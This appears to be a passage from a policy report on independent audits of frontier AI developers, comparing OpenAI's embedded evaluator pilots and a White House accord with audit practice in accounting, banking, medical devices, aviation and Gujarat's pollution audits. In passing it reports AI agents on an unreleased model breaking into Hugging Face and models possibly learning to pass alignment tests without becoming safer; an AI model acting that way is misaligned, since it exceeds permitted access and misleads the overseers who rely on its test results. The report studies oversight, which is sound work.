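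OpenAI can ask all four to redact confidential information or delay publication, but Apollo's terms don't allow a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

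The rule on employees' statements could matter a great deal, because it lets the auditee supply or withhold part of the corroboration. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. There is a good reason for the rule, since one employee may be mistaken and auditors should look for corroboration anyway.

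Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's working conditions. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026 and stay for six weeks, so a public report is unlikely before mid-January 2027. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report.

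Its most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce found during its six weeks that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it would report this to the committee but could not tell the public.

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pledge remains unmet. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. The terms of that assessment will show whether OpenAI is working towards the pledge or has settled for less than it promised.

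### The White House accord

OpenAI presents these agreements as part of meeting another commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of reviewing the results. The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continuing a system of self-regulation.

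The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The deadlines also do not require audits to be repeated at any set interval.

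Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts on 1 January may have little to audit against except the company's existing policies. The companies will then write the minimum standards themselves, much as Illinois will let developers write the safety frameworks that their auditors check.

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the external auditor are both there "to monitor model safety". An auditor who took on the company's monitoring would later have to judge their own work, which independence rules usually forbid.

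It is also unclear what counts as hiring an auditor. OpenAI could cite four assessors already working or about to start, and Anthropic could cite METR. But METR's autumn assessment and Transluce's pilot are unpaid, each covers a small part of the company, and neither checks compliance with the accord. A company could meet the December deadline even if no one has agreed to audit the controls the accord is about.

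### Auditing before standards exist

The accord also does not say who is qualified to do the assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define independence or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent checks on the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. But the accord does leave this gap, and a rule against auditing controls a firm helped to design would bind Schellman too.

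Fixed standards for the models themselves are harder to write. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone knows enough yet to audit for the danger that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence so that researchers can work out what good standards would be.

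This is a good argument for sending evaluators in now, without waiting for agreed pass marks. METR had no established template for its four-company assessment in February, and later assessments can use what it learned. A standard written in 2025 might well have required tests of only the final model, and so missed the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The same argument counts against heavy redaction, because other researchers need to see the evidence if standards are to come from experience. In November they could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

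A drawback of starting without pass marks is that a company cannot fail the assessment. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold only because Anthropic had set one. Developers could reduce this problem by committing to specific limits, even provisional ones, before the evaluation begins.

Standards for how evaluators work can be set before the science of evaluation is settled. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. An evaluator can follow it whether the model turns out to be safe or dangerous. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI, and has promised to report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to share the transcripts from one training run, for example, readers would know not to treat the absence of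 findings about that run as evidence that it had no problems.

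## What does the record of audits in other industries show?

Auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit do not choose or pay them and when someone rechecks their work. The best evidence is an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence from other industries consists mainly of failures, in which auditors or regulators approved false accounts, fraudulent breast implants and an airliner model that crashed twice in five months.

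| Field | Interval | Access | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | After a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting (US listed companies) | Yearly | Books, staff, and the company's banks and customers | The company, whose independent directors choose the auditor | PCAOB, the US audit regulator | Critical opinion, corrected accounts, possible investigation |
| Bank supervision (US) | Every 12 to 18 months, and all year at the largest banks | All records and staff | Mostly the banks, through compulsory charges | Inspectors general and Congress | Orders to fix problems, fines, limits on growth |
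| Medical devices (EU) | Yearly, plus a surprise visit at least every five years | Documents, factories, product samples | The manufacturer, which chooses the notified body | National authorities | Suspended or withdrawn certificate |
| Aviation (US) | Before approval of a design, then continuing oversight | Design data, factories, test flights | Mainly taxes on air travel, though manufacturers pay employees who certify for the regulator | An inspector general and Congress | Refused approval, compulsory repairs, grounding |
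| Nuclear power (US) | All year | The whole plant | Plant owners, through compulsory fees | An inspector general and Congress | More inspections, fines, shutdown |
| Information security (SOC 2 reports) | Usually yearly | What the criteria and contract cover | The company, which chooses the auditor | Other accountants, through peer review | Critical report, lost customers |

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Nuclear plants pay for their inspectors but cannot pick them or dismiss one who finds faults. Companies do choose their accountants and notified bodies, who can therefore lose clients by being strict.

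### Resident examiners and reports on a period

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, stations examiners at the largest banks all year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same at nuclear plants. A resident inspector can ask about a fault on the day it happens, while one who visits once a year depends mostly on records. The main danger is that resident inspectors start to see things as the company they inspect does, so the Commission has traditionally moved its inspectors to another plant after at most seven years.

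Resident examiners can also miss problems when a company doesn't give them the relevant information. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives traded by its London office, even though OCC examiners worked at the bank. The bank had told them little about the trades, and a new risk model had roughly halved the reported risk. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could have the same problem.

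Information security offers a cheaper way to cover a whole year. Companies that hold other companies' data often commission a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine their security controls. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that for a Type I report, the auditor considers whether controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report covers at least six months, though some firms accept three, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked during that time.

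On 1 June, a Type I auditor of the ranking tool would have found a written procedure for testing new versions and a signed test report for the language model's 3 November release. A Type II report for the whole calendar year would have shown that the 20 June release went into use untested. But a Type II report for November to May would also have shown no problem, so readers need to check that each report starts where the last one ended.

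### Banking guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). The agencies asked banks to have each model challenged by people who had not built it. These reviewers were to check that the model's theory and assumptions made sense, monitor whether it still worked as conditions changed, and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to review every model at least once a year, including models they had bought.

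On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises. The guidance still covers validation, monitoring and suppliers' models, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

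The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's statistical formula for scoring loans but not a tool built on a language model, like the one that ranks job applications. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of such AI.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Until the reform, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

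Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, noticed that many of these audits were too cheap. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The old system had several safeguards that people now recommend for AI. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

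The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
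3. **Rechecks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

#### Effects on false reporting

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

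| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings of airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but rechecks showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

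#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at plants under the new system were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to rule out chance.

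The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant. They had good reason to think those readings were genuine, but the effect on auditors' honesty is better established than the size of the effect on pollution.

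#### Which part worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The researchers think these parts depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee but no rechecks could skip the measurements and still be paid, while one who faced rechecks but relied on plants for repeat work would still have a reason to be lenient.

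Accuracy pay started a year later, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the pay changed, with no similar jump under the old system. Auditors probably became more accurate in response, but the timing was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

In 2012 the pollution control board approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay for their audits again, but at the set fee. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the reforms.

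### What makes inspectors report more violations?

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, covers 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company carried out all the audits for businesses that bought the factories' goods. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked exits and pay below the minimum wage, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

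The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams. A team reported 4% fewer violations if one of its members had audited the factory before. Teams reported about 2% more violations for each extra course in auditing skills their best-trained member had taken, while a graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit.

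Nobody rechecked these factories, so auditors who reported more violations may have been stricter rather than more accurate. Still, the results suggest that training in auditing matters more than general education, and that familiarity makes auditors slightly less likely to report problems.

Restaurant inspections support the point about familiarity. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) allowed for differences in inspectors' strictness and found that an inspector new to a restaurant in Florida reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They concluded that inspectors probably pay more attention the first time.

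### Four failures and the reforms that followed

#### Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships outside its main accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen therefore had to judge work it had helped to design, and could lose both fees if it upset Enron.

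The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of choosing the auditor, and required the partner leading the audit to change every five years. It also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

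#### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee about money in a Singapore bank without asking the bank directly. An auditor of the hotel chain would make the same mistake by accepting the provider's screenshot of the logs instead of retrieving them.

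In 2021, Germany removed exemptions that had let some companies keep the same audit firm for more than ten years. It also tightened the limits on consulting by auditors, made them liable for larger sums and strengthened its financial regulator.

#### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for most of the 2000s. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The notified body TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, but it announced its visits, which gave staff time to hide the silicone and the purchase records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures.

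The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old rules did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices, unless they had evidence of a problem. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires surprise visits during which the notified body must test samples from the factory. The AI Act lets notified bodies retest stand-alone systems during periodic audits but requires neither retesting nor surprise visits. A provider could therefore deceive auditors as PIP did, by showing them a different version of its model.

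#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

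Boeing had also made the software much more powerful after its first safety assessment, and some of the FAA staff reviewing the aircraft did not know about the change. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. The EU AI Act carries a similar risk because the ranking tool's provider assesses itself, and the engineer who signs its test reports may answer to a manager who has promised customers a release date.

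### Choices for AI audits

#### Who selects and pays the auditor

New York City could apply most of Gujarat's system to its bias audits. Several firms already do these audits, and the city's rules define the calculation. The city could assign a firm to each employer at random, set the fee, and have a second firm redo one audit in five from the original records.

If each audit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a firm that falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). Rechecks would therefore be better at catching habitual leniency than a single favour. They would not reach employers that never commission an audit.

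Regulators would find it harder to assign auditors at random to frontier AI developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. After excluding evaluators with conflicts of interest or without the right skills, a regulator might have only one or two left to choose from.

Changing who pays would be easier. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. The cost seems manageable, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which the Illinois law applies. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses they cover. A qualified applicant who never learns why the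 tool ranked them 150th is unlikely to sue, so the insurer probably won't have to pay for the lost job.

Changing who pays would still leave evaluators dependent on developers for access, as METR was during its unpaid work at Anthropic.

#### Rotation

Gujarat's old system made plants change audit firms every three years, but a plant could choose another lenient firm. X replaced a relatively critical auditor, which shows that a company can also change firms when no rule requires it. Rotation is therefore likely to work better if someone other than the audited company chooses the next firm.

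A new firm also needs time to learn how the system works. For complex AI systems, it may be better to keep the firm and change the lead auditor every few years, as American accounting rules require. The factory study found that familiarity had a small effect, which gives little reason to rotate whole firms more often than that.

#### Limits on consulting

A firm that helps the ranking tool's provider choose a fairness test should not later audit that test. Banning auditors from giving any advice would be difficult in a field with so few experts, and developers benefit when evaluators explain what went wrong. One workable rule would let auditors describe a fault and its likely cause but have someone else design the fix.

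#### Accreditation

An accreditation body checks that auditors have the necessary skills and procedures. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, and AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and specialties. They find the example of consumer products encouraging, because demand from regulators, retailers and manufacturers supported the growth of many competent testing laboratories.

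But accreditation does not remove an auditor's reasons to be lenient. TÜV Rheinland had official approval when it certified PIP, and Gujarat's board regularly recertified auditors who filed false reports. Accreditors should also look at prices, because a fee too low to cover the required tests suggests the auditor is skipping some.

#### An overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB to hold AI auditors to account, for example by revoking accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards.

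The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish reports on the results. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that in the 2022 and 2023 inspections of the four largest firms, 26% of the audits examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. That share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) cites a PCAOB staff report that also describes improvement across a broad range of firms.

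The audits may have improved, or the inspections may have become more lenient. The SEC removed four of the PCAOB's five board members before the PCAOB published the 2025 results (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The fee that funds the PCAOB fell by 18.4% for 2026, to $306 million (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*). In September 2026 the PCAOB also eased its quality control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

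The CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that officials may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but describes this as speculation because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft reports confidential. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall in findings, though a change in which audits the inspectors selected could also have contributed. If the audits did not improve, more companies may have to correct their published accounts in the next few years.

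An overseer of AI auditors could face the same pressure from government and from the firms it inspects. Fixed terms for board members and funding that officials could not easily cut would help. The overseer could also publish how it selects audits for inspection and how many draft findings it drops, so that outsiders could tell whether a fall in findings came from better auditing or weaker inspection.

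### Comfort or control?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that audits often reassure people without providing control over the work being audited. He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge surgery or teaching, so they instead examined each organisation's system for managing quality, and organisations learned to build systems that would pass. Audit failures usually led to more auditing.

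PIP fits this description well, because TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system while the factory was using the wrong silicone. Gujarat's old audit system fits too, because plants could buy a reassuring report for less than it cost to measure their pollution.

The results of Gujarat's new system are the best reply to Power, because they show that auditing does not have to be an empty ritual and that how a government organises it can change the outcome. In the same state, with the same pollution limits and often the same audit firms, auditors told the truth far more often under the new system and plants polluted less.

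The reply works less well for audits that examine only procedures. The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution itself, while Power mainly criticized auditors who check systems of control. Random assignment and rechecks might make auditors more honest when they issue a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but these documents would still cover only procedures.

### Where the comparison fails

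Gujarat's rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same place about ten days later. A factory boiler changes little in that time, but an AI system may change completely. Suppose an auditor tested the ranking tool in early June and an overseer repeated the test in July. The overseer would have found a much lower ratio for women because of the language model's 20 June release, and might have accused an honest auditor of falsifying the result.

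An overseer would therefore need the exact version of the system that the auditor tested, or complete logs from the time of the audit. Accountants rarely have this problem because they audit a year that has ended. Aircraft certification takes months, whereas outside evaluators of frontier models often get a few weeks or even days, according to Brundage and colleagues.

AI auditors also have fewer agreed measures. Gujarat had a known limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and the auditors and engineering colleges measured them with the same equipment. Food safety testing, another field that Brundage and colleagues examine, draws on more than a century of research. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a hiring tool's accuracy is "appropriate" or how likely a model is to deceive its developer. If two auditors disagree about such a question, an overseer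 cannot easily tell which is wrong, and cannot reward either for accuracy.

Many proposed AI audits also lack the independence that auditors in established industries must have. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that most of those it reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and concluded that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

Governments could still apply Gujarat's methods to the parts of an AI audit that a second auditor can repeat. For the ranking tool, those include checking shortlisting rates, the model version in the logs, and whether each release has a test report. Auditors would need an agreed way to measure the tool's accuracy before they could judge whether it is good enough.
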